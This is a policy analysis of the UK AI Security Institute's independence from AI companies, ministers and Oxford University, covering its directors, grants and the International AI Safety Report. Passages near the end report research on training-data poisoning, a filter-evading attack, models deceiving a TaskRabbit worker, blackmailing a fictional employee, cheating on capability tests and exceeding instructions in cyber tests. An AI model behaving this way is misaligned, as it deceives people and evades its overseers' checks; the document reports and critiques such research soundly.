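To judge whether dependence affects the Institute's work, outsiders would need a record of every model it asked to test, including the ones it didn't get. The record would include when the developer gave access, which version it supplied and what limits it set. It would also include whether the Institute's staff found serious flaws, whether the developer fixed them before release, and whether the developer asked for changes to the published report. None of this requires technical details that would help an attacker. If even the existence of a flaw was sensitive, the Institute could publish the entry later or show it to a parliamentary committee in private.

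Such a record, covering more than 30 models, could reveal a pattern. If the Institute published its worst findings as often for companies that might withdraw access as for open-weight models, which it can test without permission, the objection would be much weaker. If it published them mostly for open-weight models, the difference would need explaining, although the risk of helping attackers might account for part of it.

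In September 2026, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the Institute had taken almost two months to respond to his committee's request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date when members would be away. This may have been poor administration, but it was a bad sign for Parliament's ability to examine the Institute where the public cannot.

The most revealing cases would be those in which a company released a model with a serious flaw that the Institute had reported. The public knows about the GPT-5 vulnerabilities partly because OpenAI fixed them. Testers have found major gaps in every leading model, so developers have presumably released some models without fully repairing the flaws. The published results don't show how many such flaws there were, or whether the Institute advised against releasing any of the models.

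## The objection that government scientists answer to ministers

The Institute's scientists may be independent of the AI companies, but they work for the government. Ministers can set the Institute's priorities and decide who runs it, and they have openly done both. No one appears to have publicly accused them of changing or blocking a scientific finding, though outsiders would find such interference hard to detect.

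### The chain of command

The Frontier AI Taskforce followed ordinary Whitehall rules, although it called itself a start-up inside government. DSIT's ministers were accountable to Parliament for it, and the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, answered to MPs for its spending. The Treasury controlled that spending as it did the rest of the department's. Hogarth, as chair, reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the science secretary, which was unusually direct for the head of such a small team.

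The July 2026 reorganisation brought the Institute even closer to the Prime Minister by moving it to the Cabinet Office, which also took charge of AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the civil service. The Institute's scientists may therefore have to report dangers in a technology that colleagues in the same department are trying to spread. That tension existed in DSIT too. Dunlop called DSIT's break-up a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a research group that studies Whitehall. She pointed out that Narayan, the AI minister, now had to work across two departments. In November, according to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair.

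An Oxford professor works under very different rules from a civil servant. The 1988 Act that ended tenure for new academics also wrote into university statutes that academics could question received wisdom and voice unpopular opinions without risking their jobs. Civil servants must carry out the government's decisions, whatever they think of them, and need permission to disclose official information.

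Parliament can also protect a public body by law. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's economic forecasts, has a statutory right to decide how it does its work, and the Chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss its chair. The Institute has no such protection. Ministers created it, renamed it and moved it between departments by announcement. In its first three years it answered to three prime ministers and three science secretaries, any of whom could have changed its direction.

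### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then science secretary, changed the Institute's name and perhaps its direction. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, on 24 February 2025, Kyle (2025) explained that "Security" better described an organisation concerned with weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was dealing with through other programmes. He added that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any source and had launched a criminal misuse team there to work with the Home Office. The letter leaves little doubt that a minister could tell the Institute what to study.

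How much he changed is less clear. In his statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name matched the priorities the team had always had. Hogarth agreed that the focus had been on security from the start, according to Sims in a security trade magazine. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* quoted Kyle's promise that the Institute's work "won't change".

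However, an earlier description of the Institute's remit, published by the UK Parliament, gave techniques for detecting bias in training data as an example of the tools it might produce, so bias was once within the remit. The same document put safety and security in scope. It also already covered open-source systems, so Kyle's instruction to test open models was less of a departure than it sounded.

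Critics saw the change as political. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* mocked a government "now unburdened by those pesky ethics" and connected the new name with the government's refusal that same week to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI at a summit in Paris. Khlaaf thought the new defence partnership showed the government turning towards military and national security uses of AI, but she welcomed signs that the Institute might investigate the risks of those uses, including an adversary extracting sensitive data from a model.

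The Institute's later publications give Kyle some support. Ministers had narrowed its remit, but Summerfield's teams went on studying misinformation and the effects of AI on society, both of which TechRadar had taken "safety" to include. The Institute published the persuasion papers of 2025 and 2026, which included counts of inaccurate claims, under its new name.

Kyle assured MPs that his department would deal with bias, but 17 months later Burnham announced that he was breaking up the department. The announcement did not mention the Fairness Innovation Challenge, the main programme Kyle had cited.

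### The three directors

Hogarth has chaired the organisation, but a director runs it from day to day. There have been three since 2023.

| Director | Took over | Earlier work | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollie Ilott | 2023 | Led the Prime Minister's domestic private office | Interim director general for AI at DSIT, later head of the AI Taskforce |
| Adam Beaumont (interim) | Autumn 2025 | Chief AI officer at GCHQ | Returned to GCHQ |
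| Henry de Zoete | August 2026 | Government adviser and technology entrepreneur | Still in post in November 2026 |

Beaumont's appointment attracted the most suspicion because he came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, Transformer expected the appointment to cement the focus on national security. The Institute confirmed it only after Transformer asked about it. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* described a step towards defence and "away from safety".

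The Institute defended the choice of Adam Beaumont by citing his experience leading an AI research laboratory, handling crises and advising on security policy in London and Washington. His official UK government biography, *Adam Beaumont*, adds that he helped manage the response to major terrorist incidents. Beaumont said he wanted to build the evidence that would let the government act "with proportion and confidence".

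The intelligence connection also began before his appointment. The director of GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security all sat on the Taskforce's first advisory board. The Institute published its first trends report and its findings on Mythos while he was in charge, so if ministers chose an intelligence officer to make it more secretive, they didn't get what they wanted.

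A different worry is that De Zoete, as a former government adviser, might be too sensitive to what ministers want to hear. UKTN described him as a long-term government adviser on AI, technology and investment who had played a key role in establishing the Institute. He had also founded the company Look After My Bills. This background is a good qualification for running an organisation that has to persuade ministers. He helped to set up the Institute under a Conservative government and took charge of it under a Labour one, which makes a party-political appointment less likely.

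Leung, as the Prime Minister's AI adviser, was closer to ministers than any of the directors. According to the Cabinet Office, when she stepped back from her two jobs, Narayan thanked her for building up the Institute, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for new data centres. She was therefore helping the government expand the AI industry while in charge of the Institute's technology. There is no suggestion that either job distorted the other, but the combination is hard to reconcile with a strict separation of science from policy.

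### The dismissal of David Nutt

In October 2009 the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt as chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, in one of Britain's best-known clashes between a minister and a scientific adviser. Nutt, a professor at Imperial College London, had argued in a lecture at King's College London that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. He had also criticised the government for moving cannabis into a stricter legal class against the council's advice.

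Johnson's reason was that Nutt could not advise the government and campaign against its policy at the same time. Nutt thought he had given an academic lecture about his own field. Several members of the council resigned in protest.

The Principles of Scientific Advice to Government, which the government published in March 2010, commit ministers to respecting advisers' academic freedom. Advisers may publish their research and discuss their advice in public, even when it contradicts policy, subject to ordinary confidentiality. In return, advisers must make clear in what capacity they are speaking and accept that elected ministers may decide against the evidence for other reasons.

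The Principles cover independent advisers and members of advisory committees. They exclude scientists employed by the government, on the grounds that other professional codes apply to them. The Principles would therefore not cover a research director with a civil service contract, even one who was also a professor. Gal may have gained some protection by moving from director to expert adviser, depending on his contract.

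Nutt's council was also a statutory body, set up by the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. Johnson could still dismiss him because the Act left ministers in control of appointments.

But Nutt kept his professorship. He went on publishing about drugs and, within months, founded an independent committee of scientists to do the same. A full-time official dismissed in the same way would have lost a salary as well as a platform. Nutt's case is the best evidence that a university post protects a dissenting scientist, although his post protected only his career and his ability to speak publicly, not his role advising ministers.

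### Pressure on the Alan Turing Institute

Ministers can also steer a research body without dismissing anyone. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, is formally independent of government. It had worked on health and the environment as well as defence since 2015, but in 2025 Kyle directed it to concentrate on defence. Employees alleged that he had threatened to withdraw its funding if it refused, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025). The institute's chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she was leaving, saying that its transformation was ending and that it was the right time for new leadership.

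In its defence, DSIT said that an organisation so reliant on public money should expect the government to have "some kind of input on its future". The Turing's chair put the institute's core funding at £100m. The Turing said it was responding to a national need and would continue high-impact work on health and the environment.

In Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025), the Liberal Democrat peer Timothy Clement-Jones objected to making defence almost the Turing's only subject and to using it as cover for the institute's management failures. He said a focus on defence was not wrong in itself. Staff had also complained about the management failures, so Kyle may have had reasons to intervene that had little to do with defence. Managers reportedly told a staff meeting that ministers were not interested in research on digital society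 and policy.

The two institutes have different jobs. In *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, the technology minister Feryal Clark (2025) told Parliament that the AI Security Institute existed to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Ministers would naturally have more say over a body that advises them than over a national research centre. But ministers could redirect the Turing through its budget even though it had its own board and legal identity. The AI Security Institute has neither, and also depends on public money. If a future minister lost interest in the effects of AI on society, Summerfield's teams would have little formal protection.

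Some of this direction is legitimate. Voters can remove ministers but not professors, so it's reasonable for ministers to decide which risks to study with public money. Asking for more research on fraud is also quite different from asking a scientist to remove an awkward result, and Kyle's changes to both institutes concerned research subjects rather than findings.

### What a professor could publish or say

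The Institute doesn't appear to have published a rule on who must approve a paper or whether a minister may delay one. The code of practice for official statistics is a possible model. It lets statisticians decide what to release and when, so ministers can't hold back bad unemployment figures until after an election.

Without a similar rule, most of the evidence comes from what the Institute has released. The August 2026 report still appeared, though it embarrassed the Institute and was presumably unwelcome to ministers too. The government has been less forthcoming about access to models. When the Commons science committee asked which models the Institute had been unable to obtain, and why, ministers replied that many details were commercially sensitive, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. That reply protected companies as much as ministers, and it isn't evidence that anyone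 suppressed research.

The letter of November 2026 is harder to interpret. WSOC-TV reported that Burnham told MPs the Institute believed, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times, which judged that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July. It also quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who thought that only the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had made him take AI seriously. So officials seem to have influenced the Prime Minister here, rather than the other way round.

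Still, the public read the letter because he asked the Institute to publish it, and it supported an international agreement that he wanted to announce. A better test of whether the Institute can publish against a minister's wishes would be a report finding that an AI system the government had just bought for public services was unsafe.

In such a case, a dual post would be of limited help to a professor. Findings made with confidential access would belong to the Institute, and the professor could not publish them just by returning to Oxford. Academic freedom covers a professor's opinions and university research, but it doesn't cancel a duty of confidence to another employer. Someone who had handled classified material would also remain bound by the Official Secrets Act after leaving the Institute.

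The professor would have more freedom to choose what to study. If ministers told the Institute to stop studying bias, a full-time official would have to comply or resign, but a professor could continue studying it at Oxford with public data and open-weight models.

Academics would find it harder to dissent publicly while they held a government role. A research director on a civil service contract couldn't campaign against ministers, even in their own time as a professor. The Civil Service Code lets officials complain to managers, and then to the independent Civil Service Commission, but this process is meant for those who believe someone has asked them to break the Code. It would be more useful to a scientist whose manager wanted a misleading summary than to one who thought the Institute was studying the wrong risks.

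Resigning would be the professor's strongest option. Gal or Summerfield could have told ministers privately that he would leave if they interfered with his results. Such a threat works best if the resignation would attract attention, as a well-known professor's probably would. But it also depends on his having an active university post to return to. A scientist who had let his laboratory run down during years of government work would find it harder to leave.

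### The statute that ministers promised

In November 2024 Kyle proposed a remedy for much of this. He told a Financial Times conference that an AI bill would make the Institute an arm's-length body, independent of DSIT, as Tech Monitor reported. The change was meant to let it act "fully in the interests of British citizens", according to Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. The same bill would make developers' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding. A month later he repeated the promise of independence to MPs, but said that the law would not make the conditions for testing stricter, according to Hersey (2024), in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*.

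In January 2025 the government again promised to put the Institute on a statutory footing, in its response to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). Ministers' later answers did not repeat the commitment. In July an MP asked whether the government planned to give the Institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention the Institute. In October a peer asked about binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, described the Institute's research and gave much the same answer. Ministers are accountable to Parliament for the Institute, but these exchanges show that they can respond to questions about it without saying much.

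By then Liz Kendall had replaced Kyle, and City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* complained that a year of Labour government had produced no bill. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, held to the same position in April 2026, describing the Institute's role as building an evidence base for government decisions. In August he shifted slightly and was willing to consider regulation, though he told Reuters that public safety mattered more than "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports*. The following month, Onwurah asked in a letter published by UK Parliament whether the government was considering new statutory requirements.

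Antony Declercq led the government's work on institutional design for AI security regulation while he was the Institute's head of institutional strategy, according to his RAND staff profile. By October 2026, Taylor (2026) was describing the Institute, in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder. The legislation Burnham promised in November was a cyber security bill for essential services such as hospitals and power companies.

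Recent debate has mostly been about legal powers over companies. Kyle's 2024 proposal also included independence from ministers, which has had much less attention since. Parliament could grant either without the other. A law that forced developers to hand over their models but left the Institute inside the Cabinet Office would give ministers control of a more powerful body. An arm's-length institute without new powers would be freer to criticise the government but would still need companies' permission to test their models. It might also lose some of the easy access to the Prime Minister that made the November letter effective.

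How independent of ministers arm's-length status made the Institute's scientists would depend on its terms. A minister may be able to dismiss the chair of even a statutory council, as Nutt's case showed. The most important terms would be who appoints and removes the director, who decides what to publish, and whether ministers must give their instructions in public.

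## The objection that Oxford and the Institute fund, hire and supervise the same people

The Institute's scientists would still depend on one another even if the Institute were independent of ministers. Few people know how to attack or test a frontier model, and those who do tend to write papers together and work for the same organisations. If they also supervise each other's doctorates, assess each other's grant applications and recommend each other for jobs, the group can reward its own members without anyone intending it. Outsiders may also be unable to tell which role someone is acting in. Any small scientific field has this problem, but here much of the money is public and the advice reaches the Prime Minister.

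### A student who leads a team his supervisor advises

Davies leads a team at the Institute. Gal, one of his two Oxford supervisors, has advised the team and says he founded it. Gal was also a research director at the Institute for part of Davies's doctorate.

The arrangement is a risk because it gives Gal some say over Davies's progress in two organisations. Anyone in Gal's position would have opportunities to act improperly, and a cautious employer would want to remove them. No source suggests that either man has done anything improper, and Davies joined the Institute before Gal, so Gal did not hire his own student.

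| Decision | What could go wrong | Separation that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Davies's pay and promotion | A supervisor could favour his student or hold an academic dispute against him | A manager with no part in the doctorate decides |
| The red team's choice of projects | The team could do work that suits a thesis better than it suits the government | Another senior scientist approves the plans |
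| Davies's progress at Oxford | A student could hesitate to contradict his supervisor about a test result | The other supervisor and outside examiners judge the work |
| The contents of the thesis | It could include colleagues' work or confidential findings | The Institute clears the text and records who did what |
| Institute support for Gal's Oxford group | A student could feel obliged to back his supervisor's proposal | Davies takes no part in the decision |

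The third risk could arise in practice because Gal's group is developing a new way to train models to resist harmful requests, and the red team's job is to break such defences. If a company adopted the group's method and the red team broke it, Davies would have to report that his supervisor's idea had failed. Gal might well be glad to learn of the flaw, but a student shouldn't have to rely on that.

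Oxford's ordinary rules partly address this objection. A supervisor can't examine their own student's thesis, and one of the two examiners normally comes from another university. Creese, the other supervisor, could take over supervision if Davies and Gal fell out over government work.

The protection inside the Institute is harder to assess. The Institute has not said publicly who manages Davies or sets his pay. Irving was the team's other adviser, but he was close to the research too. He co-wrote a paper with Gal and Davies on an automated attack that needs to know only whether a company's filter has flagged each message. OATML lists 13 papers that Davies has written since joining the group, and Gal co-wrote nine of them. That is normal for a student and supervisor, but it means Gal is often advising the team on work that will carry his name.

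The overlap has also produced useful science. One of the nine papers, written with researchers from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, concerned poisoning, in which an attacker adds malicious documents to a model's training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data. The team found that about 250 documents were enough to compromise every model they trained, although the largest had more than 20 times as much clean training data as the smallest. A rule that stopped Davies and Gal from working together would put research like this at risk. Keeping Gal out of decisions about Davies's pay, promotion and management would have almost no drawbacks, and the Institute may already do so.

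### Hiring and private money

In August 2026 Gal's group advertised for a research assistant who knew about jailbreaking, adversarial machine learning or related subjects. The University of Oxford's *Research Assistant on AI Safety* (2026) offered between £35,681 and £39,424 a year on a contract ending in October 2027. The Institute has sought people with similar skills for its red team and pays its senior technical staff far more. Someone who did well in the Oxford job would be a natural applicant for the red team when the contract ended. Gal, as their manager, would be the obvious person to give a reference to a team he had advised.

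Civil service law requires departments to appoint people on merit after fair and open competition, though it allows exceptions, including for secondments and short appointments. Interviewers are also expected to declare any connection with a candidate. These rules work well to stop a manager from handing a job to a friend, but they do less about the advantage of having trained in the right laboratory, partly because that training may make someone the best candidate.

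Private funders support some of the same people. In 2026 Gal and his colleague Lin Li won $371,000 (£274,000) from the American philanthropy Coefficient Giving for work on training models to resist attack. The University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety* lists Stephen Casper of MIT as their collaborator. Casper had earlier worked with Gal on the data-filtering project, listing the Institute as an affiliation. A reviewer looking for an expert with no ties to Gal, the Institute or their funders would have to exclude many of the people best able to judge the work.

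### Oxford's share of the Institute's grants

The Institute's Systemic AI Safety Grants pay for research on protecting society from the effects of AI, such as failures in hospitals or false information in a crisis, rather than on making the models themselves safer. The Institute announced the first 20 grants, each worth up to £200,000, in *Strengthening AI resilience*. Oxford researchers led three of the funded projects.

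Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi are studying AI agents that operate a computer for their user, for example by sending emails or making bank payments. They plan to look for ways to attack these agents and to develop methods of certifying that the agents are safe. Nick Hawes, a roboticist, and Ruth Chang, a philosopher in the law faculty, are working on AI that helps people make hard choices. Chang is known for arguing that two options, such as a career in law and a career in music, can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal. Software that scores every option couldn't represent this, because it would always find a winner or a tie. The third project, led by Michael Bronstein with researchers from McGill University and the Canadian institute Mila, is about AI agents that assess whether information is true.

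| Lead organisation | Awards |
|---|---|
| University of Oxford | 3 |
| University of Edinburgh | 2 |
| King's College London | 2 |
| Ten other universities | 1 each |
| Alan Turing Institute, Health and Safety Executive and the company Newtons Tree | 1 each |

Oxford led 15% of the funded projects, if the first organisation listed for each is its leader. Those awards were worth at most £600,000 out of £4m. Oxford led one more project than Edinburgh, which was also a partner in a project led from Glasgow. Cambridge and Imperial led one each.

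More than 300 teams applied, so fewer than one in 15 succeeded. Oxford won three awards, which would match that average if it had submitted about 45 applications. It may have submitted fewer and done better than most, which wouldn't be surprising given its strength in AI. Nobody outside the competition can check, because the Institute hasn't published the number of applications from each university.

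Oxford did at least as well with another public funder, ARIA. It leads two projects in a part of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme that has nine research teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The numbers are too small for a proper comparison, but they give no reason to think Oxford does unusually well when the Institute is choosing.

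The University of Oxford's engineering department overstated the result in *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, calling the announcement a "new national strategy" when it was mostly a list of grant winners.

### Who chose the winners

Two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, ran the assessment. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to 82. An expert panel judged those on merit and potential impact. Its chair was Siân John, a member of EPSRC and chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group. The Institute then chose the 20 winners.

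The early stages were well protected against favouritism. According to the AI Safety Institute's guidance for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), the first reviewers had to come from outside both the Institute and UK Research and Innovation, the parent body of EPSRC and Innovate UK, and had to follow the research councils' principles of peer review, which require reviewers to declare their interests. The organisers could also choose part of the shortlist at random from applications of similar quality, which leaves less room for reviewers to prefer names they recognise.

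A conflict could arise at the last stage. The Institute made the final decision, which it had to base on the panel's recommendations, though it could also consider the programme's objectives. At the time, two of its research directors, Gal and Summerfield, were Oxford professors. Bronstein, for instance, works in the same department as Gal. The announcement doesn't name the officials who made the final selection, so it doesn't show whether Gal or Summerfield took part or stood aside. Civil service rules would have required them to declare their Oxford ties in either case.

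A strict rule might have excluded Gal from more than the Oxford applications. His University of Oxford page also lists him as a fellow of the Alan Turing Institute, which won a grant to study disinformation during security incidents, though there is no sign that he was involved in that project. If every such tie disqualified an expert, the AI Security Institute would have few left to consult. It would make more sense to exclude experts only from decisions about their own department or close collaborators.

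The Institute could answer most remaining doubts by publishing the panel's ranking, with the unsuccessful applicants' names removed, and a list of who stood aside from which decisions. If the panel had ranked all three Oxford projects among its top 20, it would hardly matter who took part in the final decisions, but the Institute would need to explain why if it had moved one of them up the list.

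The guidance also promised funding for groups that the Institute had "little awareness of or so far underestimated". Oxford can't have been one of them. Ulster University, Coventry University and Newtons Tree are more plausible examples, so the competition did reach beyond the groups the Institute already knew well.

But grants also bring new people into this group. The government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) said the grants aimed to "build a community of researchers" and promised to connect winners with people in government. Winners must attend regular meetings, and the Institute planned to use the first projects to decide where to offer larger grants. A researcher hoping for a larger grant has some reason not to embarrass the Institute. However, the researchers own their results and must make every reasonable effort to publish them, so the Institute can't easily suppress a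 finding it dislikes.

### The effective altruism charge

People with no conflicts of interest can still share the same assumptions. In 2023 some journalists argued that people working on British AI policy did, and that these assumptions came from effective altruism. In September of that year, for example, Politico reported on the movement's links with people and groups advising Sunak's government.

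Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. The movement took shape in Oxford around 2010, and many of its members came to regard human extinction caused by AI as one of the world's most important problems. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024, did much to develop the argument for this view in his book *Superintelligence*. Critics thought the government was focusing on this distant possibility while AI was already harming people through biased decisions, surveillance and false information.

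The claim about links had some basis. The Center for AI Safety, one of the Taskforce's first partners, had received money from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with the movement. Leung had worked at GovAI when it was part of Bostrom's institute. The 2026 grant to Gal and Li is a similar link, because it came from Coefficient Giving, the new name for Open Philanthropy.

It's much harder to infer a shared doctrine from these links. Accepting a grant or having worked in Bostrom's institute doesn't commit a scientist to Bostrom's conclusions. Li and Gal's project is partly meant to stop people from getting instructions for making explosives, which is worth doing whatever one thinks about extinction. The two Oxford professors who became research directors had made their names in other subjects.

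The systemic grants don't fit the charge well either. The Institute asked for research on risks over the next two to five years, and the winners are studying topics including training for union members, judges' use of AI and the privacy of smart glasses and other wearables. However, the £27m Alignment Project, which outside backers help fund, is almost seven times the maximum total for the 20 systemic grants. A critic could reasonably say that the Institute's largest fund is closer to effective altruists' concerns than to those of people already affected by AI.

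By 2026 critics were making a similar complaint about the AI industry. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that companies have been allowed to set the terms of the debate, and that journalists treat people who build AI as the only authorities on whether it will kill everyone. In the article, the linguist Emily Bender criticises how journalists decide who counts as an expert. The article is not about Oxford or the Institute, but its argument would apply to any public body that recruited heavily from the companies and took their view of the problem for granted.

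### What researchers on AI scheming could learn from chimpanzees

Some of the best evidence against a single school of thought comes from the Institute's own staff. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticised research on whether AI systems are "scheming", meaning covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. Scheming is one of the central fears of people who worry about losing control of AI. All 12 authors, including Summerfield, Hackenburg and Kirk, gave the Institute as their affiliation.

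They compared the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Koko, a gorilla, was said to know more than 1,000 signs. Scientists and journalists were enchanted. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist who was at first enthusiastic, recorded every session between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and did little more than repeat a demand for an orange. A simpler explanation was that Nim had learned to keep signing until food arrived. Funding for ape-language research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

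Summerfield and his co-authors thought the ape researchers had made four mistakes that research on scheming risked repeating: they had been carried away by an exciting idea, had too few safeguards against their own bias, relied on anecdotes without proper comparisons, and never made clear what would count as evidence.

A famous story about GPT-4 shows the problem with anecdotes. The model was reported to have hired a worker through TaskRabbit and deceived him into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeated the story often left out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web for the model.

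The paper also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. In some experiments, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and then showed it an unethical way to do so. In one, a model blackmailed a fictional employee after reading about his affair. Such a result proves that the model can produce blackmail, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would do so in ordinary use, especially if the scenario left it few other ways to reach its goal.

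Researchers who study scheming have some good replies. A single case is enough to show that something is possible, and a red team looking for holes in a safeguard may need only one. It's also difficult to describe deception without mentioning beliefs or intentions, although the paper recommends avoiding such language where the evidence doesn't support it. These replies don't help much in estimating how likely a model is to scheme, and for that the demand for proper comparisons seems right.

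Summerfield and colleagues wrote that they wanted better methods because they took seriously the possibility of scheming and even of existential risk. The paper therefore shows that staff could publicly challenge popular research in their own field, but not that the Institute employs people who think the whole subject is a distraction.

Other work from the Institute has a different emphasis. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that staff found cheating in every one of their capability tests. Cheating here means completing a task by exploiting a weakness in the test, which can make a model look more capable than it is. The Institute also funded a study that identified nearly 700 real-world cases of scheming and a five-fold increase in misbehaviour over about six months, according to The Guardian. An increase in reported cases is weak evidence that models are getting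 worse, because people were also using AI agents more and had become more alert to the problem. The Institute funded both this study and the chimpanzee paper, which warned against that kind of inference.

The paper is also more than a year old, and the evidence has changed. In August 2026 the Institute reported that agents had gone beyond their instructions in cybersecurity tests, and it gave the rate at which this happened, not just anecdotes. The incidents don't settle whether models scheme, because an agent can go beyond its instructions without secretly pursuing a goal of its own. But sceptics can no longer attribute all the worrying behaviour to test scenarios with invented employees and leading prompts.

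### Oxford academics outside the Institute

Oxford academics without posts at the Institute don't all agree either. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) called for better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI. This is close to the Institute's view of what is missing, and anyone who builds such tools would benefit if the government agreed.

A month later, in *AI's existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) focused more on what companies owe the public. Both are professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, the department that worked with the AI Security Institute on persuasion. They argued that when companies warn that their own technology threatens human existence, the people who fund and fuel it should demand more than promises of economic growth. The two arguments are compatible, but Osborne and Barez's would lead a minister first to better tests,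 while Mittelstadt and Wachter's would lead first to asking what the public is getting in return for the risk.

Brianna Rosen, who runs Oxford's programme on cyber technology policy, told Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* that governments can't see enough of what companies are building and lack the technical staff to oversee it. She also said that leading experts disagree about whether anyone can solve the alignment problem.

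This range of opinion makes it hard to treat "Oxford" as a school of thought. But it's only a partial defence of the Institute, because the government can still appoint people from one part of the university. Mittelstadt and Wachter's views have more influence in the Institute if its staff ask them to review a report or help choose a research question. The Institute already uses outside reviewers for its grants, and it could also ask outsiders to review some of its own findings, including people who think it is studying the wrong risks.

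## Oxford authors in the International AI Safety Report

The Institute already supports one evidence review written by outsiders, the International AI Safety Report. People from universities and research groups in many countries, including a few from Oxford, write it. Institute staff help to organise the work, but the chair, Yoshua Bengio, has the final say over the text. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner.

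### How the report comes together

The governments at the Bletchley summit agreed to support a shared review of the science, and the UK commissioned Bengio to lead it. The UK government set out the ground rules in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document dated 1 February. When it launched the rules, it explained that they drew on the practice of bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments.

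Bengio decides the report's scope and final wording, and appoints the writers, who draft the text, and the senior advisers, who guide them. An Expert Advisory Panel comments on the drafts. The governments invited to Bletchley nominate most of the panel's members, and the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominate the rest. The secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. If members can't agree, Bengio decides, and anyone who still objects to the near-final text can have their view noted in a footnote or appendix.

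Governments have less control over this text than over the IPCC's, where their delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. An IPCC delegation can hold up a sentence it dislikes, while a nominee on Bengio's panel can only object. But ministers may find it easier to ignore a text they never had to approve.

The report has had three main editions. The interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024 with 75 contributors. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with 96. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February 2026, with more than 100. The team also issued two shorter "Key Updates" in October and November 2025, because Bengio thought the field was moving too quickly for one publication a year.

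For the 2026 edition, outside specialists reviewed early drafts on their subjects. The panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then commented on a combined draft, and the writers decided which suggestions to accept.

The panel for that edition had nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". The named members represent 29 countries and the three international bodies. The United States is not among them, although in July 2025 the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* still included a lawyer from the US Commerce Department. Nobody appears to have explained the change. Most of the companies whose models the report assesses are American, so the lack of an American nominee could make people in Washington less likely to take the report seriously.

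### Contributors from Oxford

Four people appear under the University of Oxford in at least one of the five contributor lists.

| Contributor | May 2024 | January 2025 | Updates, October and November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Margetts | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Ben Garfinkel | None | Writer | None | Informal reviewer, with no affiliation given |
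| Ben Bucknall | None | None | Writer | Chapter lead |
| Patricia Paskov | None | None | None | Writer |

Oxford therefore had one contributor in 2024, two in January 2025 and three in 2026, not counting informal reviewers. Stanford had three, four and three in the same editions, so Oxford's presence is not unusually large for a leading university. Its role has become more senior, though, as Bucknall was one of the three chapter leads in 2026. That edition's three chapters cover what AI can do, its risks and how to manage them, but the contributor list doesn't show who led which chapter.

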